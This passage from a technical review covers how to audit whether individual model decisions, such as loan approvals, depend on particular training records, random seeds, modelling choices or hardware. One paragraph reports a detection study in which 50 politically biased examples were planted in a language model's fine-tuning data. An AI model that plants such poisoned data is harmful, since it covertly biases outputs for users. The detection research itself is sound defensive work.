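The search was more informative when the training data had a systematic fault. In another test on the loan data, the researchers gave 40 per cent of borrowers an arbitrary "tag X" and the rest "tag Y", then marked 90 per cent of the creditworthy tag X borrowers as defaulters. For misclassified people with tag X, 60 per cent of the reversing set came from the falsified records, compared with 23 per cent for people with tag Y. An auditor who runs the search for many refused applicants could look for this kind of concentration.

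### Masking and leverage

Before this work on individual predictions, Broderick, Giordano and Meager developed nearly the same sort-and-add procedure for statistical conclusions. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* estimates the smallest share of the data whose removal would overturn a conclusion chosen by the analyst, such as the sign of an effect or its statistical significance. Repeating the analysis once without the records selected for removal gives an exact lower bound on the worst-case change. In one influential microcredit trial, dropping 15 of more than 16,500 households produced a statistically significant result of the opposite sign.

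*Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* points out that the estimates are most accurate for small sets. However, they can still miss a very small set whose removal would reverse the result. Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 points around a line with a slope of −1 and added one point at x = y = 1,000,000. The outlier pulled the fitted slope to nearly +1, and removing it would have restored the original slope. The influence estimate selected a different point and predicted that the slope's sign would not change.

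This happens because an example's influence on the slope is proportional to its residual, the gap between its outcome and the fitted line. An extreme outlier pulls the line so close that its residual almost disappears. It also has nearly all the leverage, so the influence formula is wrong in the same way as in the three-point example, but by far more. Calculating the exact effect of each single removal solves this case.

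Measuring the exact effect of removing each point separately also fails when there are several outliers. Huang and colleagues placed ten points far from a cloud of 1,000, which changed the fitted slope from about −1 to 0.52. Removing any one of the ten changes the slope little because the other nine remain, an effect statisticians call *masking*. When allowed to remove ten points, both additive methods chose a mixture of outliers and ordinary points, and the slope stayed positive after refitting. An auditor relying on either method would have wrongly reported that removing ten points could not make the slope negative.

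The same failure occurred in real data. In a study of 65,539 mouse brain cells, removing 172 cells reverses the association between two genes, but neither additive method found a reversing set even when allowed to remove 656. Greedy removal found one. It deletes the record with the largest exact effect, refits the model, and repeats, so each outlier's effect becomes visible as the others are removed. The greedy method passed every test in the study. On simulated data with 75,000 records and 50 features, it took about 76 seconds, while the additive methods took a few hundredths of a second.

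Greedy removal can still go wrong because it never takes back an early choice. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, avoid this for regressions with one coefficient. Removing a set S lowers the coefficient by exactly

(sum of xᵢrᵢ over S) / (sum of xᵢ² over the remaining records),

where xᵢ is the feature and rᵢ the residual. The numerator is a simple sum, but the denominator shrinks with every removal, so the records interact. To find the best set of k records, the algorithm:

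1. starts with a guess η for the largest possible change;
2. gives each record the score xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ²;
3. selects the k highest scores and calculates the change that removing those records would cause;
4. uses that change as the new η, and repeats until the set stays the same.

The final set is provably the most influential of its size. Finding which 100,000 records to remove from a million took less than a fifth of a second. Removing one record reversed the sign of the estimated effect in two of seven microcredit trials, and removing 15 or fewer from each trial reversed it in all seven. In the Mongolian trial, greedy removal got stuck on a less influential set, and the gap widened as the sets grew.

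The method also works for a prediction from such a model, which is the coefficient multiplied by the person's feature. When the regression includes other features, the result is exact only if the adjustments for them stay fixed while records are removed. The method does not apply to logistic regression or neural networks.

There is no comparable guarantee for neural networks. Additive scores tend to count near-duplicates several times. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) instead choose examples one at a time, accounting for what the earlier choices already contribute. They removed the chosen examples, retrained, and counted how many previously correct predictions became wrong. On small pictures of clothing, their methods reversed more predictions than every additive method at every set size. On CIFAR-10, TRAK almost matched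 them, and on a language task an influence-function method was better for small sets. An auditor of a neural network could try several search methods and keep the smallest set whose removal reverses the decision after retraining.

Redundancy also matters when researchers use scores to decide which data to keep. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports that training on images selected by first-order influence gave worse results than training on randomly selected images.

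### Proving that a decision cannot change

Failing to find a small data change that reverses a decision doesn't prove that none exists. For some simple models, though, an auditor can calculate the worst case exactly. In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) first define all the data sets that might plausibly have existed, such as every version of the original with up to k labels corrected. A decision is robust if it would stay the same whichever of these data sets the model was trained on.

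They solve this problem for linear models fitted by least squares, with errors only in the labels. The person's prediction is then a weighted sum of the training labels,

z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ,

where the weights z depend on the features but not on the labels. Changing one label moves the prediction by zᵢ times the size of the change, whatever happens to the other labels. Relabelling leaves the Hessian untouched, so masking can't occur, and sorting and adding gives the exact answer. If the k most damaging changes together fail to cross the threshold, no other k changes can.

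The table shows the percentage of test cases whose decisions provably cannot change when a given share of training labels may be wrong.

| Data set | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage applications | 93.9 | 79.4 | 61.3 | 33.7 | 0.4 |
| Income above $50,000 | 91.1 | 67.8 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 98.3 | 93.1 | 84.4 | 60.8 | 13.1 |

If 1 per cent of the mortgage labels are wrong, correcting them is guaranteed not to change the decision for 61 per cent of applicants. For each of the other 39 per cent, some combination of errors would change the decision, but that combination differs from person to person, and real errors are unlikely to be exactly the most damaging ones.

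The guarantee also depends on which errors the auditor considers possible. When Meyer and colleagues allowed 12 per cent of the income labels to change, no decision was robust, but more than 60 per cent were robust when only the labels of White people recorded as having high incomes could change. A stronger penalty on large parameters also made more decisions robust but somewhat reduced accuracy.

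Checking 10,000 people exactly took about six minutes. A faster method, which calculates a range for each coefficient once and reuses those ranges for everyone, took half a minute but could prove much less. In one comparison with 2 per cent of labels in doubt, the exact method certified about 80 per cent of cases and the faster method certified none.

Removals are harder to certify because they change the curvature. For linear regression, Rubinstein and Hopkins's ACRE algorithm calculates upper and lower limits on how far removing any k records can move a coefficient. In *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025) tested ACRE on simulated data with 1,000 records. With one feature and up to 5 per cent of records removed, the upper limit was at most 1.3 times their theoretical estimate of the smallest worst-case change. With 200 features, the upper limit became too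 loose to be useful once removals exceeded about 3 per cent.

*Proofs as Explanations* (2025) proposes a certificate that the person concerned could inspect. The certificate is a small subset of the training data that establishes the prediction even if up to a set number of examples are corrupt. The proof assumes that some model of the chosen type would fit the rest of the data, which an auditor could rarely assume of noisy credit records.

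### When one person's record decides another's case

The smallest possible reversing set is a single record, which may belong to someone other than the person the decision is about. Black and Fredrikson (2021) introduced the term *leave-one-out unfairness* for outcomes that depend on whether one other person is in the training data. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Wang and Liu, 2022) describes it as a question of how stable a model is when a single training point is added or removed.

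How often this happens depends on how many people score close to the threshold and how much a single record can change a score. If only 30 of the lender's 50 borrowers had repaid, the applicant would score exactly 0.60 and still be approved, but removing any one of those 30 records would lower the score to 0.592, and the applicant would be refused. The student's essay shows that one record can decide a case in a model with thousands of training examples, but it was a selected example, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

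An auditor can measure the rate directly for a small model by removing each record in turn and counting the changed decisions.

### The worst case and the typical case

A worst-case search and a bootstrap audit can lead to opposite conclusions about the same decision. In the lender's file of 5,000 records, removing 251 repaid loans chosen by the search reverses an approval that almost always stays the same when the data is resampled. If the auditor removed 251 records at random instead, the score would have to fall by about 13 standard deviations to cross the threshold.

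Azar and colleagues worked out when removing a very small set of records can matter in ordinary linear regression. If the records are independent and have no extreme values, removing any k of n records changes a coefficient by at most roughly (k/n) log(n/k) times a constant that depends on the data. Removing a handful of records from a large dataset therefore has little effect, but removing a fixed share can still change the coefficient substantially, however large the dataset is.

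They then examined studies where removing a few records did reverse the result. In data on household spending from a Mexican aid programme, removing 21 of 3,769 households changed the sign of one estimated effect. One of those households spent about 20 standard deviations more than the mean. In another study, which used satellite images of night-time lights, the influential records came from only a few countries and years, so they were not independent.

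Changing the loss function made the sign harder to reverse in most cases. Azar and colleagues refitted the aid data with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of records with large errors. Reversing the sign then took 124 removals instead of 21, and in five of the six groups of households it took between two and six times as many as before. In the sixth group, five removals were enough under either loss, but the original estimate had not been statistically significant.

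An auditor who finds that a tiny change to the training data reverses a decision should check the affected records for extreme values, duplicates and a common source before calling the decision arbitrary. If the records are sound and the decision rarely changes when the training data is resampled, the change shows how someone could reverse the decision by tampering with the data, but it gives the applicant little reason to think that chance decided the case. If resampling often reverses the decision, the applicant can challenge it without showing that any particular record is wrong.

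## Separating the effect of the data from training randomness and modelling choices

If an auditor retrains a neural network on resampled data and a decision changes, the data may not be the cause, because a new random seed alone can also reverse a decision. Before attributing the change to the data, the auditor has to know how much the prediction varies across random seeds when the data stays the same.

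### Why identical data can produce different models

Training usually starts from random parameters and works through the examples in small random batches. A neural network's loss has many low points, and the starting parameters and the order of the batches determine which one a run ends near. Two runs can fit the training data equally well but score the same applicant differently. This is most likely for applicants unlike anyone in the training data, because the data do little to constrain the model's predictions for them. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a random draw from a probability distribution over models, which is determined by the training set.

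Attribution scores vary for the same reason. *F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits in two orders that were identical except that two images of the same class swapped places. One of those images had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later.

### Splitting the variance

Let D be the training sample, S the random choices made during training, and f the resulting score for one person. The law of total variance divides the variance of f into two parts:

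Var(f) = Var(E[f | D]) + E[Var(f | D)].

The first part of the variance, due to the data, is how much the average score over all seeds varies between training samples. The second part, due to training randomness, is how much the scores vary between seeds for one training sample, averaged over samples. For ordinary logistic regression, the second part is zero.

An auditor can estimate both parts with a nested experiment:

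1. Draw K bootstrap samples from the training set.
2. Train M networks on each sample, each with a new seed.
3. For each sample, calculate the average and the variance of the M scores.
4. Average the K variances to estimate the seed part.
5. Calculate the variance of the K averages and subtract the seed part divided by M. The result estimates the data part.

The subtraction in the last step corrects for the seed noise that remains in an average of only M scores. If the result is negative, the auditor reports zero.

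Suppose the lender replaces its simple model with a small neural network, and an auditor trains three networks on each of three resamples. These scores for the applicant are invented.

| Resample | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.0016 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.0004 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.0016 |

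The seed part of the variance is the average of the last column, 0.0012. The variance of the three averages is 0.0016, and subtracting 0.0012/3 leaves a data part of 0.0012. The data and the seeds therefore each account for half of the total variance. Without the subtraction, the auditor would have overstated the data part by a third.

The same nine networks also show how often decisions differ. With the threshold at 0.60, two of the networks trained on resample A refuse the applicant and the other seven networks approve. Among pairs trained on the same resample, 2 of 9 disagree, or 22 per cent. Among pairs trained on different resamples, 12 of 27 disagree, or 44 per cent. Changing the data as well as the seed doubles the rate of disagreement.

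Nine networks are far too few to support a finding. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent interval for the variance of three averages runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate. With ten resamples, as in Jain and Bates's experiments, it runs from about half the estimate to 3.3 times the estimate. When the data and the training seed contribute similar amounts of variance, an auditor limited to 20 training runs will estimate the data's contribution better from ten resamples with two seeds each than from five resamples with four seeds each.

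The split also helps the lender choose how to reduce the instability. Collecting more records of similar borrowers should reduce the data part. The lender can reduce the seed part by averaging the predictions of several networks trained on the same records with different seeds.

### One particular model or the learning procedure

Training randomness also makes the question "what would have happened without these records?" ambiguous. Ilyas and Engstrom distinguish two versions. One is how this specific model would have behaved if its training data had been different and every random choice had stayed the same. The other is how the learning procedure would behave on the changed data, averaged over its random choices.

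Most attribution methods address the second version, and Ilyas and Engstrom show why this limits how well they can predict any single model. Let f(w) be the score after training with example weights w, and f̂(w) an attribution method's prediction of that score. The expected squared error over training randomness is

(f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²].

The first term is *reducible error*, which is zero if the method predicts the average score exactly. The second is *irreducible error*, the variance between seeds, which no attribution method can reduce. Suppose that, without one branch's loans, the applicant's score would average 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.04 across seeds. Even an exact prediction of that average would typically miss the score from one retraining by about 0.04. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 31 per cent of retrained networks would still approve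 the applicant.

MAGIC fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, which makes the irreducible error zero. A record with weight zero keeps its place in its batch but contributes nothing. Deleting the record and reshuffling the rest would change every later batch and reintroduce training randomness.

With a perfect method for single models, an auditor could also answer the question about the learning procedure by averaging the method's predictions over many seeds. But an auditor who has only the average can't tell how any one model differs from it.

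An applicant who contests a refusal is asking about the model that made it, so the effect on that single model seems the natural answer, although it depends on an arbitrary random seed. Suppose removing one branch's loans from the training data reverses the refusal under the original seed but under only half of the others. The loans did affect this decision, but the lender can't expect the same result when it next retrains. To decide whether to drop those loans, the lender needs the average effect across seeds.

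An observation's effect is also ambiguous when a model's decisions affect what data it later receives. For example, a lender sees repayment records only for people it approved. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) gives an example where an observation's effect changes sign depending on whether the later data stay fixed or change with the altered model.

### Records that change the spread but not the average

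Averaging over seeds can hide an important effect of a record. Suppose the applicant's score averages 0.62 both with and without a certain record, but removing the record raises the standard deviation across seeds from 0.01 to 0.05. With normally distributed scores, the chance of refusal would rise from about 2 per cent to 34 per cent. An attribution method that predicts only the average would give this record an attribution of zero.

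Mlodozeniec and colleagues define a record's influence as the difference between the distribution of outputs from training with the record and the distribution from training without it. An auditor can measure the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the *Wasserstein distance*, which reflects how far the outputs in one distribution would have to move to match the other. To estimate these without retraining, the auditor trains several networks on the full data with different seeds, uses unrolling to predict how each network's output would change without the record, and compares the predicted outputs with the original ones.

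In a simulated regression with one feature, removing one example moved the average prediction at a test point more than removing any other. A different example ranked first by Wasserstein distance. Removing it shifted the average only modestly but sharply widened the spread between training runs. On handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues identified examples whose removal was predicted to reduce the variance with little effect on the mean, and retraining confirmed this.

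They also ranked random subsets of two training sets by the effect of removing each subset. The top tenth by change in mean and the top tenth by change in variance shared 8 per cent of their members on the concrete-strength data and 11 per cent on the digits. Unrelated rankings would share about 10 per cent, so knowing a subset's effect on the mean was almost no help in predicting its effect on the variance. These figures are imprecise because the reported scale implies only 20 subsets, so each top tenth contains just two.

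Of the methods compared, only unrolling predicted changes in variance well. An auditor who has only enough compute for influence functions may therefore miss the records that keep a decision stable. However, the same work gives a firmer basis for using influence functions on neural networks. Under certain conditions, including step sizes that gradually shrink, the result of unrolling approaches the influence function at whichever local minimum the run reaches. In a test on the concrete data, the correlation between the two rose to about 0.9 late in training.

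Mlodozeniec and colleagues also suggest why earlier leave-one-out tests on neural networks, such as those of Basu, Pope and Feizi, gave poor results. Removing one example usually changes the output much less than changing the seed does. In their own test, predicted and actual effects were almost uncorrelated across single training runs, but the correlation approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds.

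Such a check can take hundreds of training runs. The score from the lender's invented network has a variance of 0.0012 between seeds, and removing one repaid loan from the training data of the lender's original model lowered the score by about 0.008. For an effect of that size to reach two standard errors, an auditor would have to train about 150 networks with the loan and 150 without it.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

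Panda and colleagues treat this comparison as a statistical test. Their null hypothesis is that a model was trained on all the data, and the alternative is that it was trained without a particular group of examples. The more easily a test can use the model's behaviour to distinguish the two hypotheses, the more influential the group is.

How much a training example's effect varies between training runs can matter as well as its average effect. Suppose removing one harmful example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point but only in one run out of ten. The average effects are equal, but a developer who will retrain once should remove the first, while one who will train many models and keep the best gains more by removing the second.

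A full description of the test would be a curve showing the lowest possible rate of misses, β, for each rate of false alarms, α. Such curves can cross, in which case neither example is clearly more influential. Panda and colleagues prove that when training consists of many similar steps, the curve approaches the one for telling apart two normal distributions with variance 1 whose means differ by μ. A single number then describes it:

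μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ is 1, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate detects the removal 26 per cent of the time. If μ is 3, it does so 91 per cent of the time.

Estimating μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so the f-INE algorithm takes its measurements within one run. At each checkpoint, it measures how closely the gradient for the test case matches the gradients of a batch that includes the examples in question, then repeats this for a batch without them. It also trains a second model alongside the first and subtracts that model's signal, so that measurements from successive checkpoints depend less on one another.

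Panda and colleagues tested f-INE by adding 50 instructions with responses biased against Joe Biden to the fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. The 20 per cent of examples that f-INE ranked highest included more than 60 per cent of the planted ones, compared with 44 per cent for LESS, an existing method that averages gradient similarities over training. The relative variation of f-INE's scores across three seeds was 64 per cent lower than that of LESS's scores.

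These are good results for finding planted data, but they don't show that μ predicts how retraining would change a decision. The method also uses checkpoints from one run in place of many independent runs. The algorithm reports the largest value of μ across all thresholds, so even a record with no effect will tend to get a μ above zero. A large μ means only that an effect is easy to detect. If removing a record always lowered an applicant's score from 0.700 to 0.699, μ would be very large, but the lender would still approve the applicant.

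### Models that are about equally accurate

Modelling choices are a third source of disagreement, since other reasonable features, settings or types of model might have given the applicant a different decision. Researchers call the set of models whose accuracy is close to the best the *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) traces the term to the statistician Leo Breiman, who used it in 2001. Predictive multiplicity occurs when models in this set give the same person different predictions.

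Frohnapfel and colleagues consider only models whose accuracy is within a set tolerance of the best model's. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* uses any satisfactory model as the reference instead of the best one, so an auditor could start from the model the lender uses.

The Rashomon set overlaps with the other two sources of disagreement. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) notes that multiplicity can remain even when all modelling choices are fixed, because of noise in the data and randomness in training. Changing the seed and drawing a bootstrap sample are also practical ways to find members of the set.

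An auditor can't simply add modelling choices as a third term in the variance formula, because the formula requires probabilities. Sampling from a population provides them for the data, and a random number generator provides them for the seeds, but nobody draws a model type or a list of features from a known distribution. This is one reason research on multiplicity often counts conflicting models or looks for the most extreme ones. For example, *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) measures how far one person's scores can vary across the set of models.

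Accuracy limits how much the models can disagree. Two models that are each wrong on 10 per cent of cases can disagree on at most 20 per cent of cases, when their mistakes never overlap. For a large set of models that are each wrong 30 per cent of the time, the average disagreement between pairs can't exceed 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42 per cent. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, derived a tight limit of this kind for any finite set of models. The models they built to predict reoffending agreed far more often than the limit required. The existence of many equally accurate models therefore does not by itself show that decisions about many people are arbitrary.

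### Whether to count only accurate models

Cooper and colleagues count every model, accurate or not, because they want to know how much the learning procedure's decisions depend on the training sample. They argue that work on multiplicity usually ends by choosing one model from the set, which only moves the arbitrariness to that choice. The accuracy tolerance is also a matter of judgement, and test accuracy is itself noisy. With 1,000 test cases, two equally good models that disagree on a tenth of them will typically differ in measured accuracy by about one percentage point by chance. A strict tolerance would therefore exclude some models only because of noise in the test results.

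Frohnapfel and colleagues start from the affected person's complaint that another model of similar accuracy would have decided the case differently. A much less accurate model can't support that complaint, since the lender had a good reason not to use it. Suppose 80 of 100 retrained models are accurate and approve an applicant, while the other 20 are inaccurate and refuse. Self-consistency over all 100 models is 0.68, but the accurate models all agree.

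The two approaches differ less if the auditor takes the definition of a learning procedure literally. If the lender tests every new model and discards those below some accuracy, that test is part of the procedure, and the auditor should apply it after every retraining. If the lender has no such test, it might have used any of the 20 inaccurate models, so the auditor should count them. Singh and Castillo combine the approaches in another way, by calculating self-consistency within a set of similarly accurate models.

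Some disagreement remains about models that the lender would never have built, such as a decision tree at a firm that uses only logistic regression. Such a tree can show that the lender had an equally accurate alternative, but it is not evidence that chance in the data decided the case. An auditor should report the two findings separately.

### The same model on different hardware

Even a single trained model can give the same person different decisions on different computers, because many graphics processors round numbers more coarsely to save time. *Same Model, Different People* measured the effect on fairness audits, keeping the trained model, records, threshold and audit code fixed. The tasks covered income, employment, mortgage lending and hospital readmission within 30 days.

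For a language model with four billion parameters, strict 32-bit arithmetic gave the same answer as 64-bit arithmetic for all 204,204 decisions on three processors. A faster format called TF32, which rounds numbers more coarsely before multiplying them, changed 41 decisions on one Nvidia processor and 39 on another. Of the 58 decisions that changed on at least one of the two, only 22 (38 per cent) changed on both. Repeating a run on the same processor changed the same decisions, so rerunning the audit on one machine would not have revealed the problem.

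Rounding can reverse a decision only if the score is closer to the threshold than the rounding error. Such reversals were therefore rare under TF32, affecting at most 0.035 per cent of decisions on any task. Changing the arithmetic alone never reversed a decision by logistic regression or boosted trees, so a lender using either has little reason to worry about rounding. Compressing a model to run faster had much larger effects. An 8-bit format changed up to 4.1 per cent of the language model's decisions on a task, though the 4.1 per cent came from the readmission task, where the model did little better than guessing.

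Compression also changed the result of some audits. One test allowed a gap of at most 5 percentage points between the rates at which a model selected men and women. A larger language model, with 24 billion parameters, failed this test in strict 32-bit arithmetic, with a gap of 5.7 points, but passed in the 8-bit format, with a gap of 4.2 points. The 8-bit version also selected more people, 54 per cent instead of 45, and it failed when the researchers made it select the same number as the 32-bit version. The 32-bit version's gap was close enough to the limit that a different sample of people could also have changed the result. No change of format altered a result under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that compares selection rates between groups.

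*Same Model, Different People* recommends that auditors list the acceptable hardware and number formats before scoring anyone, run each configuration twice, and report the range of results separately from sampling uncertainty. An auditor can check a single disputed decision without retraining by scoring the applicant again in both the lender's own configuration and strict 32-bit arithmetic.

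## What the sampling assumptions guarantee about one person's prediction

All the resampling audits described so far assume that the lender's records are independent draws from the applicant's population. Independence means that someone who already knows the population's overall rates learns nothing about one loan's outcome from another's. If the records depend on one another, or the applicant comes from a different population, the bootstrap still produces a figure for self-consistency, but that figure no longer estimates how often a new sample would change the decision.

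Some methods need only *exchangeability*, a weaker condition. Records are exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint probability unchanged, so a record's place in the file carries no information. Independent draws from one population are always exchangeable. Names pulled from a hat without replacement are also exchangeable, but they aren't independent, because a name that has been pulled can't be pulled again.

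### Records that depend on one another

Suppose the lender's 5,000 records belong to 1,000 borrowers with five loans each, and the outcomes of any two loans to the same borrower have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average outcome is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be for independent records. An ordinary bootstrap draws loans one at a time, which breaks up each borrower's group of loans. It estimates a reversal rate of about 0.2 per cent for the applicant's approval, when the true rate is nearly 5 per cent.

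The *cluster bootstrap* fixes this by drawing borrowers with replacement and taking all five loans of each one. Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation of the area under the ROC*, compared it with the ordinary bootstrap on simulated antibody tests with six samples from each of 100 pigs. They used each method to calculate 95 per cent intervals for the test's AUC. When differences between animals made up 45 per cent of the variation, the ordinary bootstrap's intervals contained the true value only 74 to 82 per cent of the time. When those differences made up nearly all of the variation, this fell to between 55 and 65 per cent. The cluster bootstrap stayed at about 94 per cent throughout. A third scheme, which also resampled within each animal, gave unnecessarily wide intervals when the animals barely differed, about a third wider than the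 cluster bootstrap's. An AUC summarises many cases, but the ordinary bootstrap would understate the variation in one person's score for the same reason.

The cluster bootstrap is unreliable when there are too few clusters. *Learning Gaussian graphical models from correlated data* reports simulations of family data in which the method produced about 1.5 times the intended rate of false positives with 40 families. With 120 or more families, the rate was correct in the simpler tests. By this standard, records of 100,000 patients from 12 hospitals are a small sample, because they contain only 12 clusters.

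The right unit to resample also depends on the person whose decision is being audited. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, distinguish predicting for a child in a new classroom from predicting for another child in a classroom already in the data. If a model will serve new hospitals, the auditor should resample whole hospitals. If the patient attends a hospital already in the data, many resamples of whole hospitals would omit that hospital and exaggerate the instability, so the auditor should keep every hospital and resample the patients within each. *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies and large clustered data* describes a matching check on accuracy, in which the model is trained on all clusters but one and tested on the one left out, leaving out each cluster in turn.

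### Trends and changed populations

Loans made around the same time can also fail together, for example when a large employer closes. The *block bootstrap* draws runs of consecutive months instead of single loans, which keeps most of the related records together. The runs have to last longer than the dependence between loans, and the file has to contain enough of them.

Resampling does not correct for a steady trend. If the repayment rate rose from 56 per cent among the oldest loans to 68 per cent among the newest, every resample of the whole file would average about 62 per cent, however the auditor drew it. The lender has to include the trend in the model or give recent loans more weight, and the auditor then has to repeat that step in every resample.

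Resampling old records cannot show how people in a new region will repay. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* classes bootstrapping as internal validation, which estimates performance only for the population used to develop the model. If only the mix of borrowers has changed, the auditor can reweight the records to match the new mix, as long as they include enough people of each kind. If similar people now behave differently, the auditor needs new records.

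### Errors that every resample contains

Even with independent records from the right population, an audit can't detect an error that runs through the whole file. Suppose 68 per cent of a certain group repay, but faulty software records 15 per cent of their repaid loans as defaults. The recorded repayment rate is then 0.68 × 0.85, or 57.8 per cent, which is below the lender's threshold, still 60 per cent. A model trained on 50 of these records would approve the group about 43 per cent of the time, by luck. With 5,000 records, fewer than one model in 1,000 would approve it. The extra data makes the decision almost perfectly stable, but it is wrong because the group's true repayment rate is above the threshold.

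Random mistakes are easier to notice than systematic ones because they make similar records inconsistent with each other. Nodet and George's method found randomly mislabelled images almost perfectly. A systematic mistake produces consistent records, so the model fits them well and its predictions hardly vary.

Resampling can also fail to flag unreliable predictions for a group missing from the training data. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2022) argues that no number of bootstrap samples or ensemble members can account for people the data do not represent. Predictions for such people sometimes vary a lot. But a simple model may extend the pattern it learned from everyone else in much the same way each time it is retrained, so the predictions agree whether or not the pattern holds for the missing group.

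Finding a shared error requires evidence from outside the file. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, recommend estimating uncertainty only from well-measured, representative data, and only for models whose predicted risks match observed ones. In their example of a model for breast cancer recurrence, patients in a separate data set with a predicted risk of 0.20 had an actual risk between about 0.25 and 0.45. The bootstrap could not have revealed this gap if it came from a difference between the two populations. But even a new data set won't reveal errors in the outcomes if the same faulty software recorded them.

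### A stable decision about an uncertain outcome

Even when a decision is stable and correctly calculated, the outcome can also remain unpredictable. Suppose a second lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of default is at most 45 per cent, and the true chance for a group of matching applicants is 40 per cent. The table shows what happens as the lender collects more records of such people.

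| Matching records | Standard deviation of the score | Models that refuse | Self-consistency | Approved borrowers who default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.069 | 23% | 0.64 | 40% |
| 500 | 0.022 | 1% | 0.98 | 40% |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | almost none | 1.00 | 40% |

More data settles the decision but leaves the last column unchanged. Bladt and Lemvig (2026) prove a general version of this in *Consistency of Honest Decision Trees and Random Forests*, for trees that use some records to choose their branches and others to calculate their predictions. With independent data and certain smoothness conditions, the predictions approach the true average outcome for people with the same features. In this example they would approach 0.40, not an individual borrower's actual outcome, which is either 0 or 1.

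Clinical data show both kinds of uncertainty. *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* estimates a 0.443 probability of allergic sensitisation for patients with one combination of blood markers, because some people with those markers are sensitised and others are not. Another combination occurs in only 36 participants, and its bootstrap intervals are much wider.

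Stabilising one person's score can take a surprisingly large amount of data. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) simulated a population in which one predictor mattered and ten were noise, then trained 1,000 models at each of several sample sizes. For a person whose true risk was about 0.5, models trained on 100 people gave estimates from 0.14 to 0.85. A sample of 385 was enough to estimate the population's average risk to within 0.05, but estimates for individuals still varied widely. With 5,000 people, this person's estimates stayed within about 0.1 of the true risk.

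### The jackknife+

An interval for the outcome itself has to allow for both instability and noise. The *jackknife+*, which Barber, Candès and colleagues introduced in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019), builds one from leave-one-out models:

1. Remove training example i, retrain, and measure the new model's error on that example. Call the size of this error Rᵢ.
2. Use the same model to predict the person's outcome, then subtract Rᵢ to get a low value and add Rᵢ to get a high value.
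3. Repeat this for all n examples.
4. Choose a target miss rate α. The lower end of the interval is the low value ranked α(n + 1) from the bottom, rounded down. The upper end is the high value ranked (1 − α)(n + 1) from the bottom, rounded up.

With the three records used earlier, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 4), the leave-one-out models predict 2.46, 2.60 and 2.00 for a person with x = 2. Their errors on the omitted records are 0.23, 0.60 and 1.00. Subtracting each error from its prediction gives low values of 2.23, 2.00 and 1.00, and adding it gives high values of 2.69, 3.20 and 3.00. With α = 0.25, the interval runs from the smallest low value, 1.00, to the largest high value, 3.20.

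Barber and colleagues proved that the interval contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − 2α if the records and the new person are exchangeable and the learning procedure does not depend on the order of the records. No other assumptions are needed, so the guarantee holds even if the model predicts poorly. For the three records the guarantee is only 50 per cent, but with α = 0.05 and at least 19 records it is 90 per cent.

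The proof compares every pair of records among the n training examples and the new person, using a model trained without either record. The record with the larger prediction error loses the comparison. If the interval misses the new person's outcome, that person has lost at least a share 1 − α of their comparisons. Records that lose this often are also compared with each other, and only one record can lose each comparison, so at most a share 2α of the records can lose this often. Under exchangeability, the new person is no more likely than anyone else to be one of these records, so the probability that the interval misses their outcome is at most 2α.

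The factor of 2 can't be removed without further assumptions, since Barber and colleagues built an artificial case where coverage is close to 1 − 2α. In practice they usually found coverage near 1 − α. The older jackknife interval, which centres on the full model's prediction, has no such guarantee and can miss the true value every time. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) attributes this to the full model being trained on one more example than the leave-one-out models, which makes their errors not quite comparable with the full model's.

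The guarantee can be stronger when the model is stable, meaning that removing one training example changes a new person's prediction by more than ε with probability at most ν. If the auditor then widens the interval by 2ε at each end, coverage is at least 1 − α − 4√ν. For a model that averages the outcomes of the K most similar people among n records, ε = 0 and ν = K/n, because the prediction can change only if one of those K people is removed. With K = 10 and α = 0.1, the bound is 86 per cent for 100,000 records. For 1,000 records it is 50 per cent, which is weaker than the general guarantee of 80 per cent.

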